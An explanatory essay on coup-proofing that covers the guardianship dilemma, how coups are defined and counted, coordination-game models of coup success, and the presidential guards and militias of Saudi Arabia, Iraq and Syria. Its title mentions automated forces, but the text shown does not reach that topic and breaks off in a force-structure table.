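# Coup-proofing: how rulers divide their security forces, and what automated forces would change

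## Coups and the ruler's problem with his own guards

A ruler needs armed men to hold off foreign armies, rebels and rivals, but those men are also the people best placed to remove him. Political scientists call the measures rulers take against this danger coup-proofing. Some concern soldiers' pay and careers. Others divide the security forces into rival armies, guards, militias and intelligence services, so that no unit can take power alone.

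A force strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to remove him, a problem known as the guardianship dilemma. *Coup-proofing and civil war* (Sudduth 2016), a review of the research, describes a trade-off between protection by the military and protection from it. An army able to defeat rebels is also able to take the capital, and if the ruler weakens it until it can no longer threaten him, he has less to send against the rebels. A small palace guard does not solve the problem, because a guard that can defeat the ruler's attackers can also turn on him.

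Niger's presidential guard has shown both sides of the dilemma, overthrowing one ruler in 2023 and defending his replacement in 2026. On 26 July 2023 members of the guard overthrew the elected president, Mohamed Bazoum, and their commander, General Abdourahamane Tiani, took his place, as Modern Ghana's *Africa coups* recounts. On the night of 28 to 29 August 2026 soldiers in the capital, Niamey, tried to seize the presidential palace, the airport and the national television station. State media spoke of hundreds of disaffected soldiers, according to The National's *Niger crushes mutiny attempt at key airbase* (2026), and allAfrica's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (2026) called the fighting the most significant challenge to the regime since 2023. The presidential guard led the counter-attack, with help from the Russian paramilitary group Africa Corps, and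 retook the city's air base by evening, as allAfrica's *Emmanuel Macron sous le feu des accusations de l'aes* reported.

### What counts as a coup

The political scientists Powell and Thyne compared the definitions of a coup in 14 earlier studies and drew up their own in a 2011 paper, *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*. They define a coup attempt as an illegal and open attempt by soldiers or other members of the state elite to remove the sitting chief executive.

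Powell and Thyne count an event as a coup attempt only if it targets the chief executive. They exclude the 1959 crisis in Argentina because military pressure forced out President Frondizi's cabinet but Frondizi stayed in office. The act must also be illegal, which rules out a Thai general's blunt advice to his prime minister to step down in 2008. Finally, there must be a visible move to take power. Powell and Thyne exclude plots and rumours because the press often misses them and because governments have reason to invent them as a pretext for repression. This affects any study of coup-proofing, because a conspiracy that such measures stop at the planning stage does not appear in the data.

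Powell and Thyne define coup plotters more broadly than many earlier researchers, who counted only soldiers. In 1962 Senegal's prime minister, Mamadou Dia, tried to take power and failed because he could not win support across the military. A list restricted to military plotters would leave out failed attempts like his and so make coups look more successful than they are. Powell and Thyne's definition sets no minimum number of deaths, and most attempts are bloodless.

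Powell and Thyne count a coup attempt as successful if the perpetrators seize power and hold it for at least seven days. The Soviet plotters of August 1991 deposed Mikhail Gorbachev for only three days, so their attempt counts as a failure. Powell and Thyne admit that the one-week threshold is somewhat arbitrary, but researchers can check whether it was met. They considered asking instead whether the plotters installed a government of their own choosing, but that requires knowing what the plotters wanted, and coup leaders nearly always say that they want democracy.

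Several other kinds of upheaval resemble coups, and earlier lists of coups often included them. The table gives Powell and Thyne's distinctions. The examples are also theirs, except for the self-coup, which comes from the Council on Foreign Relations' *Coups and Other Irregular Leadership Changes*, a guide for American policymakers.

| Event | What separates it from a coup | Example |
|---|---|---|
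| Revolution or mass protest | The population drives it, without an attempt by insiders to seize power | South Korea, 1960: student protests lead to President Rhee's resignation |
| Civil war | Groups outside the state fight the government | El Salvador, 1981: first major offensive of the FMLN rebels |
| Assassination | The killer comes from outside the government, or has no wider plan to take it over | Rwanda, 1994: killing of President Habyarimana |
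| Self-coup | The ruler himself breaks the law to keep or enlarge his power | Tunisia, 2021 |
| Foreign invasion | Another state's army does the work | Uganda, 1979: Tanzanian troops drive out Idi Amin |
| Mutiny | The men defy their officers and leave the ruler alone | Nepal: police revolt over food rations |

Some events fit more than one category. The killing of King Faisal II of Iraq in 1958 was both an assassination and part of a coup, because the killers belonged to a conspiracy inside the state. Coup plotters want more than the ruler's death. James Quinlivan, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, points out in *Coup-Proofing* (1999), an article on the Middle East, that they want power for themselves and so need the rest of the government to accept them quickly. The military may also take over a state already weakened by protest or violence, as in Egypt in 2013 and Sudan in 2019, which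 the Council on Foreign Relations calls "endgame" coups. Coups can also start civil wars. Powell and Thyne found 38 events in one widely used dataset of armed conflicts that they think are better described as coups.

The fighting in Niamey in August 2026 was a borderline case between a coup attempt and a mutiny. Russia's ambassador called it a mutiny, and the soldiers' demands were unknown in the first days. Powell and Thyne tentatively listed it as a coup attempt on their data page.

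### How often coups happen

Powell and Thyne built their list by merging the 14 earlier datasets into 2,141 candidate events and checking the doubtful ones against newspapers and other records. They ended with 457 coup attempts from 1950 to 2010, of which 227 succeeded. The attempts took place in 94 states, with 169 attempts in Africa, 145 in the Americas and 12 in Europe. Attempts were most frequent in the mid-1960s and became rarer afterwards, though not steadily. Of the 18 attempts between 2003 and 2010, 12 succeeded.

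The working paper *coups and regimes* uses a later version of the same data and reports 491 attempts from 1950 to 2023, of which 245 succeeded. The success rate has therefore stayed at about one half. Over more than 12,000 country-years (one country observed for one year), that is about 4 attempts per 100 country-years. The Council on Foreign Relations also counts more than 490 attempts since 1950. These totals are provisional, because Powell and Thyne announced on 29 August 2026 that larger updates within weeks would bring substantial revisions.

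Researchers who define coups differently get quite different numbers. The *Coup d'État Project* at the University of Illinois's Cline Center lists 1,161 events between 1945 and early 2026. Of these, 281 are conspiracies, which Powell and Thyne would leave out. The remaining 880 are still far more than Powell and Thyne's 491, and five extra years at the start can hardly explain the whole gap. Counts for single countries differ too. Quinlivan counts fifteen successful coups in Syria between 1949 and 1970, three of them in 1949, while the data in *coups and regimes* include only eight for the whole period since 1950. Any estimate of how much a measure reduces the number of coups therefore depends on which list it uses.

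### Coup-proofing, and the part of it that divides

Quinlivan defines coup-proofing as "the set of actions a regime takes to prevent a military coup". He studied Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria, and found five elements common to all three:

1. The ruler fills the posts that matter most in a coup with people bound to him by family, ethnic group or religion.
2. He creates an armed force parallel to the regular military, as a balance against it.
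3. He sets up several internal security agencies with overlapping duties, which watch the military and one another and report to him by separate channels.
4. He encourages technical competence in the regular military.
5. He finds the money for all this.

The fourth element seems out of place, because skilled officers should be better at coups as well as at wars, and much of the later literature treats coup-proofing as lowering competence. The fifth element, adequate funding of the parallel forces and the security agencies, matters because a parallel army needs its own pay and equipment, and Quinlivan counts it as a separate policy.

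The second element is called counterbalancing. It means setting armed forces outside the regular army's command against that army, which is the main force under the defence ministry or general staff. Each of these outside forces is called a counterweight. A counterweight may be a presidential guard, a militarised police force or a militia, but it must be able to fight in the capital, where coups are decided. It must also have a separate command, because a guard regiment that takes orders from the army's chief of staff adds to his forces and gives the ruler no protection from him.

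Quinlivan's definition of coup-proofing covers anything a ruler does to prevent a coup. Rulers can make soldiers less able to carry out a coup by setting up counterweights to the regular military, rotating commanders frequently, purging rivals and limiting contact between branches. They can also make soldiers less inclined to attempt one by offering higher pay, bigger budgets and attractive posts.

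A simple formula in *coups and regimes* makes the difference easier to see. Let p be the chance that a coup succeeds, B what the plotters gain if it does, and C what they lose if it fails, which may be their lives. A coup is worth attempting when

p × B > (1 − p) × C,

which is the same as saying that p must be greater than C / (B + C). If gain and loss are equal, as the paper assumes for convenience, the plotters need a better than even chance. If failure costs three times what success would bring, they need better than three chances in four. Counterbalancing lowers p. Good pay leaves p where it is, at first, and works on the other two terms, because a contented officer has less to gain from a new regime and more to lose from a failed attempt.

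A ruler who buys loyalty with a larger military budget may be safer at first but in more danger later, because the money also buys vehicles, weapons and men that raise p. Sudduth reports a consensus among researchers that larger budgets make coups more likely to succeed, and cites statistical studies in which higher military spending is associated with more successful coups. The spending is also hard to cut. Officers who expect a cut may stage a coup to prevent it, and in a dictatorship, where they know little of the ruler's plans, they may do so because they wrongly believe a cut is coming.

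For this reason Sudduth uses the word coup-proofing only for measures that reduce the ability to carry out a coup. Dividing the security forces is one such measure, and the main subject of what follows. But the two kinds of measure overlap. An officer who expects to fail will usually not try, so a measure that reduces ability also discourages attempts. It can also make a coup more appealing, since an officer who sees a rival guard get the best equipment may resent it.

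Not all rulers divide their forces. Sudduth cites Biddle and Zirkle's comparison of Iraq during its war with Iran and North Vietnam during its war with the United States. Saddam Hussein, who had good reason to fear a coup, purged and replaced officers and built paramilitary forces. North Vietnam's leaders had little fear of a coup and relaxed their control over the army. This complicates the evidence, because the rulers who take the most precautions tend to be those who were already in the most danger.

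### Independent and correlated decisions

Whether dividing his forces protects a ruler depends on how the units' decisions are related. Two decisions are independent if knowing one doesn't help you predict the other, and correlated if they tend to go the same way.

Suppose a woman going on holiday asks two neighbours to water her plants, which will die only if both forget. Each neighbour forgets one time in ten. If they forget independently, both will forget about one time in a hundred (1/10 × 1/10). But if they are a married couple who share a calendar, so that when one forgets the other does too, the risk is one in ten, the same as if she had asked only one of them.

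A ruler may keep two units near his palace, each able to stop the other. If each has a one in ten chance of joining a plot, and they decide independently, the chance that both join is one in a hundred. With a third such unit, the chance that all three join is one in a thousand. But units whose officers attended the same academy, or whose men have all gone unpaid for the same three months, are more likely to turn together, so counting the units overstates the ruler's safety. Sudduth lists limits on communication between branches and on joint training among the usual coup-proofing measures. These limits make it harder for officers in different units to act together, but they do not address a grievance that every unit shares.

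## Why a coup depends on other units, and how division stops it

Coup plotters usually control only a small part of the armed forces. Units outside the plot could often crush it if they acted together, so the plotters need them to join or at least stay in their barracks. A ruler divides his forces to try to ensure that at least one unit will fight the plotters.

### From plot to acceptance

According to the strategist Edward Luttwak's handbook *Coup d'État* (1968, revised 2016), plotters infiltrate a small but critical part of the state and use it to displace the government from the rest. The bureaucracy keeps working but takes its orders from new people, which is why Luttwak thinks a coup needs an organised bureaucracy to take over. He also thinks that power must lie with a small group and that no foreign state can be in a position to reverse the result.

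During the plot, the main danger is betrayal, since any officer the plotters approach may report them. Just before the coup begins, small covert teams seize the leading members of the government. Other teams then move at the same time, some entering guarded sites such as the palace, the army headquarters and the police command, and others taking the communications centres so that the government cannot broadcast and loyal units cannot coordinate. Matthews (2025), in *If You’ll Be My Bodyguard*, found that coups are more likely to succeed when the plotters capture the ruler, and that a presidential guard makes his capture less likely.

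Even after a perfect seizure, the plotters hold only a few buildings and perhaps a few prisoners. Most of the army is elsewhere and has not yet taken a side. Luttwak therefore advises plotters to move as fast as possible and neutralise loyal forces before they can react.

In the preface to the 2016 edition of his book, Luttwak writes that security officials from more than one country told him it had influenced their precautions against coups. By far the most important precaution, in his view, is to keep military, paramilitary and other security organisations entirely separate, so that none has a monopoly of force. Rulers typically have a guard with enough heavy equipment to resist the regular army, and a palace force of at least several hundred men close to them.

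### Each officer backs the side he expects to win

The political scientist Naunihal Singh thinks accounts like Luttwak's make a coup look too much like a battle. His book *Seizing Power* (2014) compares three views of why coups succeed. The historian Orbach sets out these views in a review, *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (2017).

Singh interviewed officers who had taken part in coups in Ghana, for and against the government. Most told him that they had looked for the likely winner, for their own sake and their soldiers', and that their political beliefs had little to do with their choice, which suggests that a coup is unlike an election. They did not want to lose men in a hopeless cause or fire on fellow soldiers, according to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, which may be why coups kill so few people. Singh also disputes that a coup is like a battle, which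 the side with the better troops and tactics should win. Both sides want to rule the country without ruining it, so they hold back from using their full force, and when one side starts to lose, its men usually surrender or flee.

Singh concludes that a coup is a coordination game, in which each person has a reason to do what the others are doing, so his choice depends on what he believes they will do. Singh models a coup as the battle of the sexes, a textbook game in which a couple want to spend the evening together but prefer different entertainments.

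This version uses two units and invented numbers. The commander of a tank regiment wants the ruler gone, and the commander of an infantry brigade wants to keep him, but both would rather be on the same side than fight each other. The first number in each cell is the outcome's value to the tank commander, and the second is its value to the infantry commander.

| | Infantry joins the coup | Infantry stays loyal |
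|---|---|---|
| **Tanks join the coup** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Tanks stay loyal** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

An equilibrium is a pair of choices from which neither commander would gain by switching alone. If both join, the infantry commander is not happy, but by switching he would drop from 1 to 0. If both stay loyal, the same is true of the tank commander. So there are two equilibria, one in which the coup succeeds and one in which the ruler survives. (There is also a third, in which both choose at random, but it breaks down as soon as either commander leans slightly one way.)

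Let q be the chance that one commander thinks the other will join. The tank commander does better by joining if 3q is greater than 1 − q, or when q is above one quarter. The infantry commander does better by joining if q is greater than 3(1 − q), or when q is above three quarters. Although he prefers the ruler, he will help overthrow him if he is sure enough that the tank commander will join. Because each commander's choice depends on what he expects the other to do, unpopular plotters can win and popular ones can lose.

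### Why plotters seize the broadcaster

For plotters who want to change what officers expect, a broadcast works better than individual phone calls. An officer who gets a call does not know who else has had one or how the others reacted. A broadcast reaches everyone at once, and everyone who hears it knows that the others are hearing it too. Game theorists call this common knowledge, an idea Singh borrows from the political scientist Michael Chwe, as Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* explains.

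Singh thinks plotters should use their broadcasts to announce that they have already won, that nearly all of the military supports them and that any resistance is minor, rather than spend time arguing that their cause is just. The claim may be false when they make it and become true because officers believe it. Singh calls this "making a fact", according to the magazine Australian Outlook. He attributes the failure of Hugo Chávez's coup attempt in Venezuela, which had wide support, to a garbled message.

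The failed Soviet coup of August 1991 is hard to explain by firepower. The plotters had far more force than their opponents, and top military leaders supported them. Boris Yeltsin, who led the resistance, persuaded the public and the army that the plotters were feeble old men whose soldiers were deserting them. The plotters came to doubt that their troops would obey, and at the last moment called off an attack on the parliament building.

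Other cases are harder for Singh to explain. In Turkey in 2016, the plotters took over the state broadcaster and CNN Türk and still lost. They had failed to capture President Erdoğan, who spoke to the nation through an aide's iPhone, and crowds surrounded their tanks. Orbach concludes that no one can now monopolise the news in a modern country, so each side has to claim victory while the other does the same. He also doubts Singh's view that street protest rarely stops a coup. The Strategy Bridge raises the possibility that Singh has cause and effect reversed, and that plotters can broadcast and be believed only where the army already thinks the ruler illegitimate.

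Orbach also disputes Singh's view that ideology has little effect on a coup's outcome. In Tokyo in February 1936, junior officers with more than a thousand soldiers occupied much of the city centre, and for some hours undecided officers seemed ready to join them. After the emperor ordered the army to put the revolt down, nobody of importance could support the rebels, because soldiers regarded his word as divine. In Germany in July 1944, both sides assumed that the army would not follow the conspirators while Hitler lived. When they heard on the radio that he was alive, even earlier supporters of the plot began to abandon it, although the conspirators kept repeating that the whole army was with them.

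These cases are evidence against the claim that ideology does not matter, but they do not refute the coordination game. A Japanese officer in 1936 could be fairly sure what his colleagues would do once the emperor had spoken, whatever he thought of the rebels. Shared beliefs affect the result by determining which predictions about other people are credible. These beliefs also vary from country to country. Singh took seven of his eight case studies from Ghana, and Anderson (2016), in *A Dissertation on the Strategic Logic of Military Coups*, argues that a country where bloodless coups are routine needs a different analysis from one like Chile, where a coup was a complete break with legitimacy.

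### How doubt about the ruler's strength settles the matter

The two-unit game has two equilibria and gives no reason to expect one over the other. Economists address this with a global game, in which each player has his own slightly inaccurate estimate of the regime's strength. Baker, Eltokhy and Guo (2026) use one to model coups in *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change*.

Let θ be the share of potential participants whose support the coup needs. If θ is zero or less, the regime falls anyway. If it is above 1, the regime survives even if everyone joins. In between, the result depends on how many join. People whose estimate of θ is very low will join whatever they expect others to do, and people whose estimate is very high will stay out. People with slightly less extreme estimates can take these two groups' choices as given when they decide. Repeating this reasoning for less and less extreme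 estimates leads to a single cut-off, and everyone whose estimate is below it joins.

When the estimates are very accurate, the regime falls if θ is below B / (B + C), where B is again what a participant gains from success and C is what he loses from failure. If he would lose three times as much from failure as he would gain from success, a coup removes only rulers whom a quarter of the potential participants could overthrow. Many rulers whom a united army could overthrow therefore survive, because no one is confident enough to act.

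This solution requires people's private estimates to be accurate relative to what everybody already knows. A dramatic public event, such as a broadcast, can restore the two equilibria. The solution also assumes that people reason through many steps about one another. Baker and colleagues note that laboratory experiments give it only limited support, and that models of people who think only a few steps ahead often fit the results better.

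### Why generals succeed more often than captains

Singh divides coups by the rank of their leaders. Generals usually lead coups from the top. Majors, lieutenant colonels and colonels, who command the fighting units, lead coups from the middle. Captains, more junior officers and enlisted men lead coups from the bottom. Of the 471 attempts he lists between 1950 and 2000, 238 succeeded, and he finds that the chance of success rises with the leaders' rank.

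*Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy* (Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz, 2021) examined 477 coup attempts between 1950 and 2017. Coups by elite officers succeeded 76.4 per cent of the time, and coups by combat officers 29 per cent. Elite officers are those who already belong to the political leadership, such as defence ministers, chiefs of staff and members of a junta. All other officers count as combat officers, whatever their rank. The Egyptian coup of 1952 is classed as a combat officers' coup although a general took part. The coup of 1954 is classed as an elite one although a colonel, Gamal Abdel Nasser, led it, because by then he was a member of the junta. These two groups do not match Singh's three ranks exactly, but the pattern is the same.

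A chief of staff can call commanders to a meeting without arousing suspicion, and when he announces that the army has taken power, people tend to believe him. If the agreement beforehand is wide enough, no troops need to move at all. The battle view would predict that colonels have the advantage, since they have the tanks.

The working paper *When Coups Win* (Capozza 2026) offers a different explanation. In its model, plotters choose their moment and move as soon as their chances justify the risk of hanging, which in the notation of the previous section is when p reaches C / (B + C). The success rate therefore measures how plotters weigh risk against reward, and does not measure anything about the regimes they attack. An overall success rate near one half would mean that plotters typically have about as much to lose as to gain.

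This reasoning gives a plausible result for the figures on elite and combat officers. A group that acts once its chance of success reaches 76 per cent stands to lose about three times what it could gain, while one that acts at 29 per cent stands to gain about two and a half times what it could lose. Generals near the top of a regime do have much to lose, and a captain may have little. Generals may therefore succeed more often because they coordinate better or because they wait for better odds, and the success rates alone are not enough to tell which. Junior officers may also overestimate their chances.

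Capozza's argument implies that coup-proofing could work well without changing the success rate of coup attempts. If a ruler creates a new guard and the plotters' chances fall, they will wait until their chances recover. There will be fewer attempts, but those that do take place will succeed about as often as before. This would fit the long-run pattern, in which attempts have become rarer while their success rate has stayed steady, though Baker and colleagues point out that stronger regimes, weaker motives or changes in information could also have made attempts rarer.

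Capozza also disagrees with models that count participants. In his model, a unit's weight depends on its arms, its place in the chain of command and its distance from the centre of power, and extra numbers add nothing. On this view, a ruler gains little from a large militia in the provinces.

### Two ways in which division could work

Dividing the security forces might stop a coup by making it harder for plotters to recruit others and keep the plot secret, or by creating a unit with its own reason to fight. The political scientist Erica De Bruin makes this distinction in *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020), a book on counterbalancing. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d’État* explains that she calls the first a coordination problem and the second a commitment problem.

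In a single army, senior commanders meet often, and a plotter can sound out a colleague over lunch. The commanders of an army, a guard and a militarised police force rarely meet, and someone will notice if they suddenly start to. The plotters may therefore have to act first and hope that the other forces declare their support afterwards. Approaching more people also increases the chance of a leak. If each approach carries a 10 per cent risk of betrayal (an invented figure), the risk of at least one betrayal is 27 per cent after three approaches and 41 per cent after five.

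The commitment problem arises even if everyone can talk freely. A presidential guard owes its pay and standing to the ruler. The plotters can promise to keep the guard, but once in power they would have good reason to disband it, since the ousted ruler might use it to return to power. The guard's officers can foresee this, so they have little reason to trust the promise.

If a presidential guard replaces the infantry brigade in the payoff table, and the new rulers would disband it after a successful coup, the value of joint success to its commander falls from 1 to −1. He now does better by staying loyal whatever the tanks do. If they join the coup, he gets 0 by fighting them and −1 by joining. If they stay loyal, he gets 3 by staying loyal and 0 by joining. The tank commander can work this out, and he stays loyal too, because joining would bring him 0 instead of 1. There is therefore no longer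 an equilibrium in which the coup succeeds.

This works only if the tank commander understands the guard's position and believes the guard can put up a real fight. It also fails if the guard leads the coup itself, as in Niger in 2023, because the guard then has no reason to fear being disbanded. In Capozza's model, undecided officers hurry to join the likely winner rather than wait for others to take the risk, because the winners purge the losers. A reputation for cruelty therefore helps plotters up to a point, but an officer gains nothing by joining a junta that he expects to purge him anyway.

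The kind of force a ruler needs depends on how division stops coups. If it works by making it harder for plotters to recruit, any separate organisation helps, even a lightly armed one, as long as its officers have little contact with those in other organisations. If it works through resistance, the ruler needs a force that can fight in the capital and would lose a lot if he fell. De Bruin's study of sixteen coup attempts points mainly to resistance.

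### Three units and a shared cause

A simple calculation, with numbers chosen only for illustration, shows how much independence between units matters. Suppose three units are outside the plot, and the coup succeeds only if all three join or stand aside. Each does so with probability 0.5 and otherwise fights for the ruler.

If the three units decide together, because they share a commander or a grievance, the coup succeeds in 50 per cent of cases. If they decide independently, it succeeds in 12.5 per cent of cases (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5).

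Real forces are usually somewhere in between. Let c be the chance that a shared cause, such as months without pay, decides the matter for all of them together. Otherwise they decide independently. With n units, each of which lets the coup go ahead with probability p, the chance of success is

P = c·p + (1 − c)·pⁿ.

Here p refers to one unit's decision and P to the whole coup. With c at 40 per cent and three units, P is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.125, or 27.5 per cent. The table gives P for other numbers of units.

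| Units outside the plot | Independent (c = 0) | 40% chance of a shared cause | Deciding as one (c = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 35% | 50% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 27.5% | 50% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 21.9% | 50% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 20.1% | 50% |

In the middle column the risk never falls below 20 per cent, which is c × p, however many units the ruler adds. Going from three units to ten lowers it from 27.5 to about 20 per cent. Halving the chance of a shared cause, perhaps by paying his soldiers on time, would achieve the same result with three units. Division also does little for a ruler whom nearly everyone wants gone. If each of three independent units would let the coup go ahead with probability 0.9, the chance that all three do so is still 73 per cent.

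The formula assumes that every unit has the same p and that any one of them can stop the coup. In practice, a tank brigade beside the palace matters more than a police post, and plotters can sometimes overpower a unit that resists. The formula also ignores the plotters' choice of when to act, and it assumes that p stays the same when the ruler adds units, although De Bruin (2021) argues in *6+1 Questions* that counterbalancing causes resentment in the military.

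Above all, the formula leaves out the effect of units watching one another. Suppose the first of the three joins with probability 0.5. The second sees this and joins with probability 0.8, and the third, seeing both, joins with probability 0.9. The coup then succeeds in 36 per cent of cases, nearly three times the figure for independent units, even though the three share no commander or grievance. Watching can also help the ruler, because a unit that openly resists at the start makes the others less willing to join.

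In Ghana in 1967, coup plotters controlled the broadcasts, and senior officers were too unsure of the situation to oppose them. Then some middle-ranking officers loyal to the government confronted and arrested the plotters. Singh presents the episode as evidence of how much a coup can achieve by controlling information. The Strategy Bridge objects that loyalty mattered more than messaging in the end. That lesson is more useful to a ruler deciding how to divide his forces.

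## Guards and militias outside the army's command

A ruler who wants at least one unit to fight for him during a coup must build it beforehand. Most states have armed men outside the army, such as customs officers and prison guards, but they could not stop a tank regiment on its way to the palace. In Quinlivan's account, a force capable of this needs enough loyal men near the capital's key sites to engage disloyal troops there and perhaps defeat them. It does not need to match the regular army in size or be able to beat it in a civil war.

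### What makes a force a counterweight

A counterweight takes its orders from the ruler or someone he trusts, and the army's command may not even know about its operations. The man who was Iraq's chief of staff in 1990 later said that the Republican Guard, the country's main counterweight, had invaded Kuwait without his knowledge.

A guard outside the army's command has its own recruits and pay, which makes it less likely to share the army's grievances. Better pay and privileges also persuade more guardsmen to stay for years, so they have more time to train.

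A parallel force needs the same kind of weapons as the army. Quinlivan insists that it be a real military, so that officers planning a coup will count it when they compare the two sides' strength. Its members must also believe they can face the army. In his view, it is almost always a ground force, because its main job is to keep troops away from the centres of power. Rulers guard against aircraft in other ways. The Saudi air force, for example, limited how far pilots could fly by restricting fuel for training flights.

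A counterweight needs a base in or near the capital. A guard stationed several hours' drive from the palace, the airport and the broadcaster may arrive after the rest of the army has accepted the new government. Bodyguards are close to the ruler, but their job is to protect him from assassins, and they are too few to fight a brigade.

A well-armed guard helps to explain why Quinlivan counts technical competence in the regular army as a form of coup-proofing. Competence makes officers more cautious. A trained officer who thinks he may have to fight the guard will want a detailed plan and several times the guard's strength before he acts. He therefore has to bring more units into the plot and exchange more messages with them, any of which the security services may intercept. Competence does not make a coup harder for a reckless officer with less training, who might just drive to the palace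 without these preparations. If Singh is right that coups depend on what people expect, he may be more likely to succeed than the trained officer.

A counterweight can also make the regular army more useful. A ruler with a reliable guard at home has less to fear from the army, so he can keep a larger one for use abroad.

### Presidential guards, militarised police and militias

Rulers have used several kinds of force to protect themselves against coups. De Bruin's data on security forces from 1960 to 2010 cover presidential guards, militarised police and militias, among others (Hamilton College, 2020). These forces differ in what they can do on the day of a coup.

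| Force | Usual superior | Usual weapons and position | Main weakness against a coup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presidential guard | The ruler or his office | Heavy weapons, around the palace and the capital | Close enough to seize the ruler itself |
| Militarised police | Interior ministry | Light weapons and armoured vehicles, across the country | Weaker than an army with tanks |
| Militia | Ruling party, tribe or the ruler | Mostly small arms, in its members' home districts | Poor training and slow to assemble |

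A presidential guard can fight within minutes, and its men have the most to lose if the ruler falls. But the ruler has less protection against the guard than against any other unit. In 2023, Niger's presidential guard detained the president in a coup.

Militarised police have everyday work to do, so a ruler can enlarge them without openly insulting the army. In the 1990s the Saudi interior ministry had more than 10,000 frontier troops and a counterterrorist force equipped for large incidents. The sociologist Morris Janowitz predicted in the 1970s that such forces might come to balance armies. According to Quinlivan, that has not happened where the army has heavy weapons.

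Militias provide large numbers of armed men cheaply. Iraq's Popular Army, which belonged to the ruling Baath Party, may have reached 650,000 men during the war with Iran in the 1980s. It had little training and few supporting weapons. Its units guarded rear areas and quiet parts of the front, and when the Iranians attacked them they often collapsed, and many of their men were captured. A militia like this can make a plot harder to hide, because its members are spread throughout society, but it is less able to resist tanks than a presidential guard or militarised police.

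### Saudi Arabia's tribal army

The Saudi National Guard is older than the army it balances. Ibn Saud, who founded the kingdom, conquered it with Bedouin tribesmen from the Nejd (the region around Riyadh), men from the towns, and a religious brotherhood called the Ikhwan. The Ikhwan wanted to keep raiding their old rivals across the new borders, and in 1929 they revolted against his attempts to control them. Ibn Saud defeated them with the help of loyal tribes. Those tribes supplied the White Army, which became the National Guard, and the Guard still recruited from them when Quinlivan wrote in 1999. The regular army began with other men, including units won from the defeated king of the Hejaz, in the west, and it continued to recruit heavily in the Hejaz.

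Ibn Saud's son Abdullah, who later became king, commanded the National Guard from the early 1960s, while another son, Sultan, ran the defence ministry. Tribal leaders were the officers of the Guard's lighter infantry units. At the end of the 1990s the Guard had eight brigades, three mechanised and five infantry, and the army had nine. A brigade is usually a few thousand soldiers.

The bases of Saudi Arabia's army and National Guard date from plans drawn up in the 1970s. The army moved to new military cities near the borders, on the likely invasion routes. Part of the National Guard went to Hufuf, to protect oil installations in the largely Shiite Eastern Province. Its other large units went to Riyadh, Jeddah and Ha'il, which put them between the army and the capital. The Guard could also use its bases in tribal territory to retake the cities Ibn Saud had conquered if a ruler ever lost them.

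The Saudis, unlike the Iraqis and Syrians, routinely gave their best equipment to regular units at the front, so the Guard's advantage was its position. They also resisted many proposals to enlarge the Guard or the regular army. Quinlivan suggests they may have feared what a more widely recruited army would do, though he also mentions a traditional disdain for regular soldiering.

### Iraq's guard, and the guard that watched it

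When the Baath Party took power in Iraq in 1968, the Republican Guard was a small formation in the capital. The party purged officers it distrusted and replaced them with party members to end the army's repeated coups. Saddam Hussein, who then worked in the party's organisation, filled the Guard with Baathists and, increasingly, with men from his home town, Tikrit.

At the start of the war with Iran in September 1980, the Guard was still only one large mechanised brigade, and Saddam kept it out of the invasion. After the army failed to take Khorramshahr, he sent in the Guard and a special forces brigade, and the city fell on 24 October. Even then, one Guard unit went back to Baghdad to protect the regime.

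The war then changed the Guard's size, purpose and recruitment. It had about seven brigades by 1986. In March 1987 Saddam met his commanders and senior officials, who feared that a purely defensive war might end in defeat, and they decided to expand the Guard into a force that could attack. It grew to 28 brigades in six commands, each roughly a division. Tikrit could not supply so many men. By 1982 the Guard had begun to recruit from other tribes, notably the Jubbur, and it now also took capable officers and soldiers from the army and drafted college students.

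Saddam had made the Republican Guard, his counterweight to the army, strong enough to invade Kuwait in 1990, but by then it included many men with no personal tie to him. He kept its Baghdad Division in or near the capital during the ground war of 1991. After the defeat he formed the Special Republican Guard from battalions of the surviving Guard divisions, choosing its men for reliability. It protected the core of the regime from everyone else, including the ordinary Republican Guard, and reportedly helped hide banned weapons from United Nations inspectors. By the late 1990s it had four brigades, and Saddam's younger son Qusay oversaw it.

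Iraq thus had an army facing its borders, a guard to balance the army, and a smaller guard to balance the larger one. Each time Saddam strengthened his protectors for a bigger task, he faced the guardianship dilemma again and responded with a smaller, more carefully selected unit.

### Syria's praetorian units

Hafez al-Assad, who took power in Syria in a bloodless coup in 1970, relied for protection on several units whose commanders each had a tie to him. His brother Rifaat commanded the Defence Companies, which began by guarding airfields and government buildings in and around Damascus. By 1982 they had three armoured brigades and one mechanised brigade, and they had priority for new T-72 tanks and surface-to-air missiles. The Special Forces, under General Ali Haydar, and the Republican Guard were also outside the ordinary army. Within the army, the 3rd Armoured Division had a base close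 to the capital and leaders personally attached to Assad, and people called it the "anti-coup" division. It was not strictly a counterweight, because it had no separate command, but it could help guard against a coup.

Assad needed these units against his brother. He fell seriously ill in late 1983 and, while recovering, began to suspect that Rifaat wanted to succeed him. Rifaat's Defence Companies were the largest force in Damascus. Assad reportedly called in the Special Forces and part of the 3rd Armoured Division to reinforce the Republican Guard, and on the night of 26 February 1984 the Guard and the Special Forces deployed in the city. On 30 March Rifaat ordered his men into Damascus in force. The crisis ended when the brothers met and Rifaat accepted Hafez's authority.

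Two months later Assad sent a planeload of senior officers, including Rifaat, to Moscow and told them to wait for instructions. He eventually called the others home, but Rifaat went into exile in Geneva. Assad reduced the Defence Companies to an ordinary army division with ordinary pay, and moved some of their men to the Special Forces and the Republican Guard.

If Rifaat's had been the only strong unit in the capital, he might have taken over before anyone could object. The other units could not easily remove him, but they gave Hafez several weeks to recover control. During the standoff, the sheikhs of one Alawite group, the Murshidiyya, were also said to have ordered their followers to leave the Defence Companies. A commander who recruits through a community depends on its leaders, who may side with someone else.

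By the end of the 1990s the three countries had the ground forces shown below. Quinlivan took the figures from the International Institute for Strategic Studies.

| Country | Regular army | Parallel forces |
|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | 3 armoured, 5 mechanised and 1 airborne brigades | National Guard: 3 mechanised and 5 infantry brigades. Royal Guard: 1 regiment, formally part of the army |
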